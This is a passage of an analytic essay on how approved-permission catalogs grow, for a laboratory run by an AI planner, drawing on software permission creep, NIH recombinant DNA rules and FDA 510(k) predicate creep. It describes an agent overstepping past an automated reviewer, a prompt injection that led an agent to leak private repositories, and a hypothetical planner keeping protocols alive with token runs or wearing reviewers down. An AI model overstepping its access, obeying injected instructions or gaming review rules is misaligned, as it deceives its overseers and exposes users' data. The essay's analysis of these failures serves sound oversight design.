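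The assumption of independence makes a large difference. If all 50 requests instead involve the same hazard, and there is a 2% chance that the reviewer doesn't know about it, then there is a 98% chance that the reviewer stops every request and a 2% chance that all 50 get through. The average number of errors is one in both cases, but independent errors tend to put one or two bad protocols in the catalog, while a shared blind spot lets in either none or all 50.

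A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers' errors are independent. If both must approve each request, and each independently makes a wrong approval 2% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 50 requests falls from 64% to about 2%. The second reviewer makes no difference if neither knows about a protocol's hazard.

Learning changes the numbers in both directions:

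| What happens after the first ten harmful requests | Chance of at least one error in 50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the error rate stays at 2% | 64% |
| The reviewer learns, and the rate falls to 0.5% | 33% |
| The requester learns, and the rate rises to 10% | 99% |

The reviewer learns only from the mistakes they find out about, and a slow side effect may take a year to appear. The planner gets an answer to every request immediately, so it can learn more easily than the reviewer, provided that its training or its notes let it use those answers.

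Fatigue has a similar effect even if the planner learns nothing. But the testers in Anthropic's study made so many mistakes that a single attempt would usually succeed, so repetition would hardly matter.

A limit on attempts helps against a persistent requester. Claude Code's automated reviewer stops the agent and escalates to a person after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. A catalog could have a similar limit, though a planner with many good ideas would reach it too. The laboratory would then have to decide which of the planner's requests to read.

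### When one approval leads to the next

So far, each decision has left the next request unchanged. People who make slippery-slope arguments claim that accepting one step makes a later, worse step more likely. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined how this can happen even when people can tell the two steps apart.

The first step can make the second one cheaper. In Volokh's example, a city that would never have paid for a network of street cameras with face recognition may add the software once ordinary cameras are in place. Suppose a laboratory's safety officer supports a protocol that heats a reactor to 60 °C but opposes one that heats it to 150 °C. The manager would have refused the hotter protocol because a reactor costs $40,000, but once the laboratory has bought one for the first protocol, the second costs almost nothing and the manager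 approves it.

The officer loses only because somebody else makes the second decision. If the officer had the final say on both, the lower price wouldn't matter, and the laboratory could have the 60 °C protocol without the other. This fits the earlier result from economics that a single reviewer with consistent preferences is much harder for a proposer to lead step by step than a group of voters is.

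An approval can also change what people think is acceptable, because they may take the existing rules as evidence of what is safe, particularly if they haven't studied the question themselves. Claude Code's automated reviewer made a similar mistake. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated something else as consent, such as the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session.

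Consistency is another reason. Once a laboratory has approved a solvent for one team, refusing a nearly identical one to another team looks unfair. NIH's biosafety rules allow some reasoning of this kind. NIH staff may treat a new drug-resistance experiment as equivalent to one the director has approved, but only if there are no substantive differences and nothing learned since that approval changes the safety considerations.

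People may also miss small changes. A reviewer who would refuse to raise a temperature limit from 60 °C to 100 °C might accept eight requests for 5 °C each, because none seems worth an argument. Comparing each request with the original limit instead of the latest one would show the total increase.

These mechanisms don't always operate. The first approval may meet the need that would have prompted a second request. A bad experience with the first protocol can make reviewers stricter. If the first approval doesn't change the cost of the second, what people believe or who decides, there is little reason to expect it to lead to the second. Before the laboratory buys the reactor, the safety officer could also approve 60 °C on the written condition that any higher limit needs the officer's consent.

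## How did permissions pile up in software?

A catalog can also grow too large because nobody removes old entries, even if no approval leads to another. In software, the buildup of access rights that happens when people add them more often than they remove them is called permission creep.

Permission creep breaks the principle of least privilege, which is that a person or program should have only the access the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle in a 1975 paper. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, a site where programmers store their projects in folders called repositories. An AI agent that summarizes the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools. One common kind of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its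 user can reach. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into using its surplus access to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

Practice departs from the principle because missing rights are much easier to notice than surplus ones. People complain when a missing right stops their work, but a surplus right doesn't interrupt anyone. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, observe that users generally contact an administrator only after being refused access, and that excessive rights may be discovered only after an attacker has exploited them.

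Suppose an administrator makes 100 access grants a month, ten of them too narrow and ten too broad. People with too little access complain, and the administrator corrects their grants, but nobody complains about having too much. After a year, 120 grants are too broad and almost none are too narrow, even though the administrator erred equally often in both directions.

### Rights that nobody removed

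*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) tracked 237 popular phone apps through 1,703 versions, covering at least three years of each app's life. At that time, users had to accept the list of permissions an Android app requested to install it. Across those versions, developers added a permission 857 times and dropped one 183 times. Changes in Android itself explained only 19 of these 1,040 changes.

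An app that adds a photo feature needs access to the camera, so an app with more permissions doesn't necessarily have too many. Wei and colleagues therefore used a program that detects permissions an app requests but never uses. They found that 19.6% of the apps acquired a surplus as they added permissions, 25.2% had a surplus from the start and kept it, and 11.6% started with a surplus and got rid of it.

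Some apps did accumulate unneeded permissions over time, but more than half of the apps that ended up with a surplus already had it in the earliest version studied. Apps that manufacturers install before selling a phone are stronger evidence that a surplus can exist from the start. About 63% of them never changed their permissions, compared with 16% of downloaded apps, yet 66% of the pre-installed apps had more permissions than they used. A laboratory that checks only additions to its catalog could miss that the catalog was too broad from the start.

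Developers do sometimes remove permissions. Facebook's app gained many sensitive permissions early on and later lost many of them. Other apps dropped a permission and then added it again, which Wei and colleagues interpret as a sign that developers were confused about what the permissions cover.

Popular apps that survive for three years may not be typical. Taylor and Martinovic (2016) looked at the whole Google Play store, taking a snapshot every three months for a year. In each quarter, about 30,000 apps, or 13.8% of those that had received an update, requested additional access to sensitive data. This figure counts only additions, so it measures the rate of new requests but not how many unneeded permissions built up.

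### Granting too much to end an interruption

People also create surplus rights all at once when they are trying to get somebody back to work. Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, studied what administrators do after a system refuses a legitimate request. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sample had 486 real cases, some from online help forums. Shen and colleagues report that the administrator introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of the cases. People who ask a forum for help probably have harder problems than usual, so the rate for routine refusals may be lower.

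Xu and colleagues attribute many of these mistakes to trial and error, and partly blame the error messages. If a message doesn't identify the rule that caused the refusal, an administrator may relax one setting after another until the error goes away. Only one of those changes may have been necessary, but once the error is gone, no complaint prompts the administrator to review the others.

Shen and colleagues adapt an example from a real case. Alice is a graduate student who volunteers to help with applications from 2021, but the web server lets only staff open them. An administrator could fix this in at least three ways:

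| Fix | What Alice can then open |
|---|---|
| Write a new rule for the 2021 folder | The 2021 applications |
| Add Alice to the existing rule for all applications | Applications from every year |
| Add Alice to the staff group | Everything that staff can open |

Alice can start work after any of them and would have no reason to report a difference. The second takes less effort than the first because it needs no new rule. In the forum thread behind this example, the answer with the most votes was to turn off the server's access control completely.

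A laboratory could easily do the same. A planner's run might fail because a protocol caps the temperature at 60 °C and the experiment needs 65 °C. A technician in a hurry could raise the limit to 65 °C, raise it to the heater's maximum, or switch the check off, and the experiment would work in all three cases.

### Rights that arrive in a bundle

Sometimes a person approves one right and the system grants others with it. Android, for example, sorts related permissions into groups. If a user has let an app read the phone's contacts, and a later version also asks to change them, Android can grant the second right without asking again because both belong to the same group.

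A platform can also stop requiring permission for a function. Wei and colleagues found that Android removed its permission for backing up data because the backup function had become available to every app by default. This removal shortened the list but let apps do more. Over the period they studied, April 2009 to December 2011, Android's list grew from 103 permissions to 165, with 68 additions and six removals.

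Programmers on GitHub use files called workflows to test and publish their code automatically. A workflow consists of jobs, and a job consists of steps, many of which run software written by strangers. Permissions apply to the whole job, so every step gets the permissions that any one step needs. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) describes a job that checks the formatting of a proposed change. One step only needs to read the proposal to find out which files have changed, but a later step needs permission to write so that it can post comments. Both steps get permission to write, so the first step could also approve the proposal.

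In March 2025 an attacker took over the component that Moazen and colleagues use in their example and made it print passwords and keys into public logs. The attack affected an estimated 23,000 repositories. Moazen and colleagues found that 46.3% of the 12,915 jobs they examined from popular repositories had more permissions than they needed.

The laboratory equivalent would be a planner's account that automatically gets access to every new catalog entry. A reviewer who approved a protocol for one project would then be approving it for every project.

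### What the 1% and the 99.8% measure

Two figures that often appear in discussions of least privilege, both cited by Parkinson and colleagues, are not good evidence that permissions piled up slowly. The first is that identities in the cloud (the accounts of people and programs that use rented computers) use only 1% of their permissions. The second is that 99.8% of GitHub workflows have more access than they should.

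The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which is based on more than 500 risk assessments. The main cloud services had over 40,000 permissions to grant, and more than half of identities were "super admins" with all of them. Even a super admin who regularly used 400 different permissions would be using 1% of the total from the first day. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions for 90 days.

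The figure therefore mostly reflects accounts that received everything at once and accounts that people stopped using. Abandoned accounts are part of permission creep because nobody removed their access, but the 1% doesn't show how much they contribute. Microsoft was also advertising a product that finds and removes unused permissions.

Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* found that 2% of permissions were used in 2023. Microsoft drew these numbers from different groups of customers, so they don't show that anyone's habits improved.

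The 2024 figures contain a good example of bundling. Microsoft counted 51,000 permissions, about 9,000 (22%) more than the year before. A super admin has every permission by definition, so anyone who kept that status through the year would have gained the new ones without asking for them and without anyone deciding they needed them.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) covers 447,238 workflows, of which only about 900, or 0.2%, set their own permissions. The other 99.8% could read and change the repository because that was GitHub's default. Koishybayev and colleagues argue that most automated testing doesn't need to change code, which is reasonable, but the 99.8% figure comes from the workflows' settings, not from a record of what each one did.

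Programmers now set permissions more often, though many still don't. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no permission settings in 71.2% of a much smaller sample of roughly 380 workflows. GitHub's experience suggests the default matters more than any later decision, because most people never make one. Koishybayev and colleagues recommended changing the default to read-only.

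### Taking rights back

Android phones can now automatically withdraw permissions from an app that nobody has opened for several months. This works well for forgotten apps, and a mistake is easy to fix because the app can request the permissions again the next time somebody uses it. But withdrawal depends only on whether somebody opens the app, so a weather app that somebody opens every morning can keep a microphone permission it has never needed. Automatic withdrawal would therefore do little about the surplus permissions that Wei and colleagues found in popular apps.

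Many organizations instead hold periodic access reviews, in which a manager goes through a list of people and confirms that each still needs their access. Like the administrator, the manager may get an angry call after removing a right but sees no harm from leaving it in place. Managers may also approve a long list without paying much attention, as people do with AI agents' permission prompts. A review probably works better if the list shows when each person last used each right, because the manager then has some evidence that an unused right is safe to remove.

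Developers can also trim permissions directly from usage records. GitHub offers a tool that reports which permissions a job used. Moazen and colleagues went further with Granite, a system that limits each step's permissions separately. Each step receives a substitute for the real access token. When the step contacts GitHub, a separate program checks the request against that step's policy and supplies the real token only if the policy allows the request.

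In a test on 42 jobs that had too many permissions, Granite removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it. In a second test, on jobs from 46 repositories, every job that worked on the ordinary system also worked with Granite, except one that Granite blocked by design. Steps took 7.9% longer on average with Granite. This is good evidence that people could remove a large part of the excess permissions with little disruption, at least in automated tasks that do much the same thing each time.

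Trimming permissions by past use can remove ones that are still needed. The file-finding step, for example, needs permission to read a proposed change because it gets the details from GitHub, but it needs no permission for directly uploaded code because it already has the files. An administrator who looked at a month of direct uploads would remove the permission, and the next proposed change would fail. Moazen and colleagues avoid this by setting the policy for each step and each kind of triggering event.

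The largest measured improvement comes from helping people grant less in the first place. Shen and colleagues built a tool, also called Multiview, for administrators who are dealing with a refusal. It works on a copy of the system:

1. It switches access checks off and on to find out which ones caused the refusal.
2. It tries different ways of relaxing those rules and keeps the ones that grant the least.
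3. It shows the administrator what else each change would allow, and to whom.

In a study with 11 professionals and 9 graduate students, the tool reduced the share of insecure fixes from 44.0% to 2.0% and the time needed for a diagnosis by 62%. The benefit in daily work would be smaller, because the study covered only five problems and the tool could diagnose only 89 of 112 real cases in a separate test. The time saved is still encouraging, because it gives a hurried administrator a selfish reason to choose the narrow fix.

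Automated advice can also make things worse. Shen and colleagues mention an earlier kind of tool that recommends fixes based on how people solved similar problems. One of its suggestions was to give every user full rights to the system.

### Would the same remedies work for a catalog?

A laboratory can log unused entries as easily as a cloud company can. Its software already handles every run, so it can list the protocols, reagents and settings that no planner has used this year. In the Toronto experiment, a log would have shown that the campaign never used the ten extra injections the researcher had allowed. Staff at laboratories and cloud companies also face the same temptation to leave unused entries alone.

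Removing entries may bring a larger benefit in a laboratory than in software, because each protocol can combine with the others. Removing eight unused protocols from a catalog of 20, or 40% of the list, cuts the number of possible four-step sequences by 87%, from 160,000 to 20,736.

Rare use, however, doesn't show that an entry is dispensable. Suppose a laboratory needs a protocol for neutralizing a spill once a year on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that a review finds no use of it depends on how far back the log goes:

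| Period covered by the log | Chance that the protocol looks unused |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 78% |
| 1 year | 37% |
| 3 years | 5% |

A laboratory that applied the 90-day period Microsoft uses to define an inactive account would usually remove this protocol. A mistaken removal would also be harder to undo than on a phone, where the user taps a button to restore a permission. The laboratory could skip some of the original tests when re-approving an entry, but somebody would still have to check that the machines and the rest of the catalog hadn't changed in the meantime.

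Frequent use is an equally poor reason to keep an entry. Parkinson and colleagues propose that regular use of a right should prompt a review of whether an AI agent may hold it permanently. They point out that regular use shows a need but not that permanent access is safe. A planner's frequent use may not even show a need, because several models in the ToolPrivBench simulations often chose a powerful tool when an ordinary one would have worked. If a planner did this in a laboratory, the log would record heavy use of the powerful protocol and none of the ordinary one, and trimming the catalog by use would wrongly remove the ordinary protocol.

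A planner could also learn to keep protocols in the catalog by running them. If a protocol is removed after 90 days without use, one small run before each 90-day limit is enough to keep it. A planner that plans far ahead and has access to its own history would have a reason to schedule that run. The reviewer should therefore look at what the runs achieved as well as how many there were.

The largest difference is that software damage can more often be repaired after a permission is removed. When an administrator cancels a stolen access token, the thief can no longer use it, but may still have copies of private data. Programmers can often restore a damaged file from a backup, whereas a laboratory has no backup of a used-up tissue sample or a corroded seal. Withdrawing the solvent that corroded the seals prevents further corrosion but doesn't repair them.

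A laboratory should therefore sort its unused entries by how much damage they could do, as well as by how long they have been idle. It should first remove an idle protocol that could ruin a shared instrument in one run, even if somebody used it last month and may have to ask for it again. A protocol for printing bacterial art can wait for the annual review.

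## How did the list of permitted recombinant DNA experiments grow?

Recombinant DNA research in the 1970s is a closer parallel to a protocol catalog than software permissions are, because scientists had to ask a committee before they could use a new biological tool. Many of the surplus permissions in software came by default or in a bundle, without anybody asking for them. To make recombinant DNA, scientists join pieces of DNA outside a cell and put the result into a living cell, often a bacterium, which copies it. NIH, which funded most of this work in the United States, issued its first rules in 1976 and had exempted much of the field from them by 1982.

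### The 1976 rules

In 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biologist Paul Berg asked scientists to voluntarily postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments until somebody had assessed the risks. In February 1975, 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and recommended precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee then spent most of that year turning these recommendations into detailed rules.

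Nobody had measured the dangers, so the committee voted on how serious they were. Fredrickson describes this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". He had become NIH's director a few months before the vote, and he issued the rules on June 23, 1976.

The rules prohibited some experiments and allowed others under two kinds of containment. Physical containment covers a laboratory's working practices, equipment and design. At the lowest level in a later edition of the rules, NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994), scientists wash their hands, never pipette by mouth and keep fly screens on any windows that open. Higher levels add safety cabinets and specially designed rooms.

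Biological containment depends on the organisms used. A host-vector system is a microbe (the host) and the DNA carrier that scientists put into it (the vector). A weakened host is unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and a well-chosen vector is unlikely to spread to other microbes. Many vectors are plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own.

NIH had to certify a plasmid before scientists could use it, so the certified systems formed a catalog of approved inputs. In January 1977, only two plasmids, pSC101 and pCR1, were certified for experiments with mammalian DNA.

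The rules were even harder to change than the list of plasmids. NIH had promised frequent revisions but set no procedure for making them. Within six months the rules clearly needed revising, according to Fredrickson, yet they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. Britain had chosen minimum rules that could develop case by case, while the Americans wrote a long code. American scientists had also asked for central decisions, because they didn't want committees at their own universities second-guessing their experiments. They soon resented needing NIH's approval for every change to a project.

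### The race for the insulin gene

In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was competing with groups at Harvard and the City of Hope Hospital to clone the rat insulin gene, which meant getting bacteria to carry and copy it. Nobody had yet cloned a mammalian gene. Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for a federal bioethics commission, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, gives the fullest account of what followed and reprints a federal court's findings about it.

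The team had tried pCR1 without success. Herbert Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, had built a plasmid called pBR322 that made cloning much easier. Its designers expected it to pass less readily between bacteria. In December 1976 Boyer wrote to ask NIH to approve the plasmid.

In January the committee provisionally approved the plasmid, but it wanted more safety data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned his laboratory from Miami with the news, and a colleague there phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich told his department chair, William Rutter, that he planned to go ahead, and Rutter agreed without checking.

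| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 15–17 | The committee provisionally approves pBR322 |
| February 4 | Ullrich and others learn that NIH has not certified it |
| March 1 | An NIH official tells Howard Goodman, Ullrich's laboratory director, the same thing |
| March 2 | Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the insulin gene |
| March 16–19 | Rutter phones NIH's deputy director, and they agree that the team will destroy the clones |
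| April 18 | NIH certifies another plasmid, pMB9 |
| May 9 | The team submits its insulin paper, which names pMB9 as the plasmid |
| July 7 | NIH certifies pBR322 |

The first breach was probably a mistake. Ullrich testified that he hadn't known approval and certification were different. A second researcher, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the rat growth hormone gene. Betlach, a technician in Boyer's laboratory, recalls in the oral history *Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory* (2002) that when she was busy, she told callers only that the plasmid was "approved". She thinks some of them took that as permission, which could explain the mistake.

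The same excuse doesn't apply to the weeks after February 4. The university's biosafety committee later reported that the team made no new clones after that date but kept growing and examining the ones it had. The work continued until at least March 3, and the committee found no satisfactory explanation for it.

### What happened to the clones

The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* reports that in October 1977 the researchers said they had destroyed the material as soon as they realized their error. The records don't support this. According to two letters that Rutter and Goodman exchanged in March, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 5, while the university's report gives March 19. Even the earlier date is four weeks after the February meeting.

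Rutter and Goodman also wrote in the letters that the team had kept the purified DNA, reasoning that any danger lay in the living bacteria. At a trial many years later, they testified that they had destroyed the DNA too. The judge did not believe them, partly because they had written the letters after they supposedly decided to destroy everything.

The trial was a patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly, but it raised the larger question of whether the team had repeated the experiment with pMB9 or had published the pBR322 results under the other plasmid's name. The team submitted its paper only three weeks after NIH certified pMB9. Betlach thinks that was long enough to repeat the experiment, since the steps were quick and Ullrich worked night and day.

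Walter Gilbert, who had led the rival Harvard group, compared the published data with Ullrich's notebook. Three of the four published pieces of DNA began and ended at exactly the same points as three clones made with pBR322, and the fourth matched other pBR322 data. Repeating the experiment would normally produce pieces with different ends. Gilbert was testifying for Lilly, but Ullrich himself agreed that the fourth piece was very unlikely to turn up twice by chance. Betlach may be right about the time available, but that doesn't explain why the ends matched.

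In 1995 the judge found that the published data came from the uncertified plasmid and refused to enforce the patent. An appeals court reversed that refusal in 1997 because a patent examiner would not have cared which plasmid the team used, but it did not reject the finding about where the data came from.

Money may explain some of the secrecy. In March 1977 Goodman was discussing the insulin work with both Lilly and Genentech, a new company that Boyer was involved in. Goodman's notes of a call to Genentech on March 15 include the words "Lay low. Not approved."

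### What Congress heard, and when

That spring, Congress was considering several bills to regulate the research. Proposals ranged from licensing laboratories to stopping the research completely until someone had assessed the risks. Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have led to a stricter law, though handling an honest mistake openly could also have reassured people.

Rutter and Goodman announced the cloned gene at a press conference on May 23 but did not mention pBR322. Rutter had told NIH's deputy director about the breach only informally, and NIH's recombinant DNA office learned of it in September from a *Science* reporter. The story appeared on September 30, and Rutter testified at Senate hearings in November. The judge in the patent case later concluded that Rutter had not been candid with the senators.

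The investigations ended without further action, and no bill reached the floor of either house in that Congress. Cook-Deegan explains that scientists were increasingly confident that accidents were unlikely, they lobbied hard, and successes such as the insulin gene drew attention to the benefits of the research. If the judge was right about the data, researchers broke the existing rules to get the insulin result, which helped persuade Congress that stricter rules were unnecessary.

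### From two plasmids to a general exemption

NIH finally revised the rules in December 1978. The new version exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others, and set out a procedure for later changes. NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee discussed it in public, and the director decided. Fredrickson notes that the procedure allowed for abolishing the rules once nobody needed them.

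The committee met about every three months, so scientists no longer had to wait years for a chance to change something. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a report for Congress, traces the main steps:

- In January 1980 NIH lowered containment for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium. Many scientists using it now had to notify only their local committee.
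- In November 1980 it lowered containment for additional hosts.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts.
- In April 1982 it reissued the rules again, keeping them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and requiring advance review for certain experiments.

About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, which shows how much the 1981 exemption mattered. The 1980 change affected a smaller share of studies because it covered only some K-12 experiments.

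The list of certified plasmids also grew. By 1994 it had 27 entries for use in a weakened strain of *E. coli*, nine of them ordinary plasmids and 18 hybrids that also work in yeast. The exemption was a larger change because most laboratories no longer needed a certified plasmid, though it added none to the list.

Other experiments got permission one at a time. The rules include a log of these decisions, called major actions, which fills about 21 pages of NIH's 2024 edition. By the 1990s many requests concerned human gene transfer, in which doctors put altered genes into patients. The Federal Register (1995), the US government's journal of official notices, describes two of them. David Curiel and Ronald Alvarez of the University of Alabama wrote on January 5 about a treatment for ovarian cancer, and Harry Malech wrote the next day about a treatment for an inherited disease. Malech worked at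 NIH, so the agency was also judging a request from its own staff.

The published reasons for approval could be brief. A Federal Register notice (1994) covers actions that the committee had recommended at six meetings since 1987. It states that all the actions complied with the rules and posed "no significant risk to health or the environment". A log of actions taken doesn't record the requests NIH refused or the scientists who gave up before applying, so nobody can calculate an approval rate from it.

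NIH invited these requests, so the list was meant to grow. In the 1994 rules, NIH urged scientists and local committees to develop simpler and more effective containment and to propose rule changes that would allow its use.

### Did the evidence justify it?

One explanation for the growth is that the original rules were too strict and people gradually found this out. Fredrickson admits that molecular biologists wrote them without enough advice from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. In June 1977, scientists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, pooled what they knew about bacterial hosts and vectors. Other scientists showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature anyway. Twenty years after the insulin experiment, Cook-Deegan wrote that the feared hazards had not proved substantial.

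The safety data on pBR322 fit this explanation. In May 1977, Stanley Falkow's laboratory at the University of Washington reported that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available. The designers had been right, but nobody had the data to confirm it when Ullrich started.

A less flattering explanation is that the people judging whether the work was safe were largely the scientists who wanted to do it. Charles Thomas of Harvard sat on the committee that developed the 1976 rules while using the methods himself, and he called the dangers "imaginary". Falkow was only a partly independent tester, since he coauthored a 1977 paper with Boyer and pBR322's designers about their new plasmids. Some overlap was hard to avoid because few people knew enough to test a plasmid, but a laboratory that wanted an independent opinion would have looked for somebody else.

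The order of events also lends this explanation some support. NIH exempted many experiments in December 1978 but didn't publish its plan for a program to assess the risks until the following April. Some risk research had started earlier, including a study by two scientists, Rowe and Martin. Opponents of the research sued to block that study in 1977, and a court turned them down the next March, so both the opponents and the scientists delayed the collection of evidence.

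Several facts suggest that the applicants did not simply control the committee. It asked Boyer, one of the field's best-known scientists, for more data when it could have approved the plasmid without asking. In December 1978 the committee gained 14 members, six of them non-biologists, and the power to appoint members passed from NIH's director to the cabinet secretary above him.

In 1981 Allen Campbell and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 call for a pause, proposed making the rules a voluntary code without penalties. The committee sent the idea to a working group, which opposed it. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version of the rules that stayed mandatory. Johnson doesn't report how the non-biologists voted, so it isn't clear how much difference they made.

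Unlike an AI planner, the scientists worked beside the bacteria, which also gave them a personal reason for caution. Betlach thought the clones were probably harmless, and far less dangerous than the viruses in a neighboring laboratory. But she wasn't sure about human DNA, and her laboratory put a whole set of experiments aside for a long time.

NIH has also added restrictions. The 2024 rules have two sections that did not exist in 1994. They require a local committee's advance approval for experiments with influenza viruses and with gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a population.

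On balance, the first explanation accounts better for the outcome, and the second is a fair criticism of how NIH made decisions before 1979. The growth of the list isn't enough to decide between them, because a careful committee would also have relaxed rules that turned out to be too strict. We can't tell from this history how the committee would have handled a popular request that really was dangerous, since the feared dangers never appeared.

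### The cost of waiting

Ullrich cloned the insulin gene in about six weeks, while pBR322 took almost six months to go from provisional approval to certification. Some of that wait was reasonable, because the safety data didn't exist until May. But NIH's recombinant DNA office was, by its own admission, "desperately understaffed", and often announced even formal certifications by phone. This made misunderstandings more likely at a time when a few weeks could decide who cloned a gene first.

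The delay also did not improve safety in this case. The team had to use pMB9 because NIH certified it first, and Cook-Deegan describes pMB9 as less effective and less safe than pBR322. A reviewer who refuses or postpones a request should therefore consider what the requester will use instead.

Slow review doesn't excuse every breach. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent 14 months seeking permission to treat patients with inserted genes. At one point he planned to cut up the DNA so that it would no longer count as recombinant and the biosafety committee would have no say. Doing so would probably have made the treatment riskier and less likely to work. In July 1980 he treated two patients abroad with intact recombinant DNA, after telling both the patients and his collaborators that he would not use it. All four outside experts who had reviewed the plan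 thought it was premature, so in his case the delay was protecting patients.

Cook-Deegan counts these as the only two known violations of the NIH rules, and he considers the system a success overall. That is a good record for rules that relied mostly on people obeying them, although the count would leave out any undiscovered violations.

An automated laboratory could prevent Ullrich's first mistake, because its software would treat a provisionally approved plasmid as unapproved regardless of what anyone had heard by phone. It would help less with what the team did after February 4, when people who knew the rule kept working because they were close to a result. Staff in that position could change the list themselves, much as the Toronto researcher entered a new limit without going through the approval step, or they could finish the experiment by hand.

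## What happens when new methods are approved by comparison with old ones?

NIH's committee judged recombinant DNA experiments against written rules. American regulators instead judge most new medical devices by comparing each with one already on the market. A laboratory could easily approve new protocols the same way, since "this is nearly the same as protocol 14" is a natural argument for adding one to the catalog.

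The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), commissioned by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the system arose. Until 1976, the FDA generally didn't review devices before they went on sale. A law passed that year sorted devices into three classes, from low risk (I) to high risk (III). Congress meant new high-risk devices to go through premarket approval, a demanding review that can require clinical trials. Most other devices could take a shorter route, called 510(k) after a section of the law.

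Under 510(k), a manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier legally marketed device. If the FDA agrees, it clears the new device for sale, and the next manufacturer can use that device as a predicate.

Clearance means only that the new device is as safe and effective as its predicate, the older device it was compared with. Every chain of predicates starts with a device sold before the 1976 law, and nobody had systematically assessed whether those devices were safe or effective. Since 1990 the FDA has been able to demand clinical evidence when a new technology might make a device less safe than its predicate. But among the devices with new technology that it ruled on in fiscal years 2005 to 2007, it found 99.5% equivalent to their predicates. This doesn't prove that the reviewers were lax, because manufacturers might submit only devices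 they expect to pass.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a device has five features: material, shape, size, power source and place in the body. A reviewer accepts any device that differs from its predicate in only one. Capital letters stand for the original features and small letters for replacements.

| Device | Features | Differences from its predicate | Differences from device 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
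| 1 | A B C D E | – | – |
| 2 | a B C D E | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | a b C D E | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | a b c D E | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | a b c d E | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | a b c d e | 1 | 5 |

The sixth device has nothing in common with the first, though the reviewer never accepted more than one change at a time. If the reviewer had compared every device with device 1 and allowed two differences, device 3 would have been the last one approved.

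Safety can decline in the same way. Suppose the tests can't detect a rise of 10% or less in a device's failure rate. Seven generations that each add 10% would nearly double the rate (1.1<sup>7</sup> is about 1.95) without any of the seven comparisons detecting a difference. Real errors go in both directions and may partly cancel out. Drift toward harm needs consistent pressure in that direction, such as from cost-cutting or a planner's objective.

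Researchers call this process predicate creep. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, looked for it in the ancestry of the Da Vinci Si, a robot that surgeons control from a console. They found 50 different devices under 15 of the FDA's product codes, which group devices by use and technology. One ancestor, a system for positioning an endoscope, has the code for operating tables. The biggest technological jumps occurred when one machine combined several lines of simpler tools.

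Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest using a change in product code as a quick sign of creep, because comparing the devices takes much longer. A device with a new code is different but not necessarily dangerous. A laboratory's software could similarly flag any request that relies on an approved protocol from another category.

### A hip assembled from precedents

DePuy's ASR XL was an artificial hip with a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades.

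The clearance depended on three features, each with its own set of predicates:

| Feature | Where the precedent came from | Why the comparison was weak |
|---|---|---|
| A porous surface that bone grows into | Mostly hips that were not metal-on-metal | They differed substantially in design |
| A metal ball in a metal cup | A small group of devices leading back to three hips from before 1976 | Those three had gone out of use because patients needed repeat surgery so often |
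| A very large ball, 57 to 63 mm across | Partly implants that replace only the ball | In those, the ball moves against the patient's own cartilage |

None of the earlier devices combined all three features. The original Metasul, a metal-on-metal hip then in use, had good clinical evidence, but its ball was at most 32 mm across and its cup had a layer of plastic inside.

The hip implant is therefore partly a case of composition, like the capped vessel in the oven. Limiting the number of changes at each step might not have helped, because the manufacturer could cite a different earlier device for each feature.

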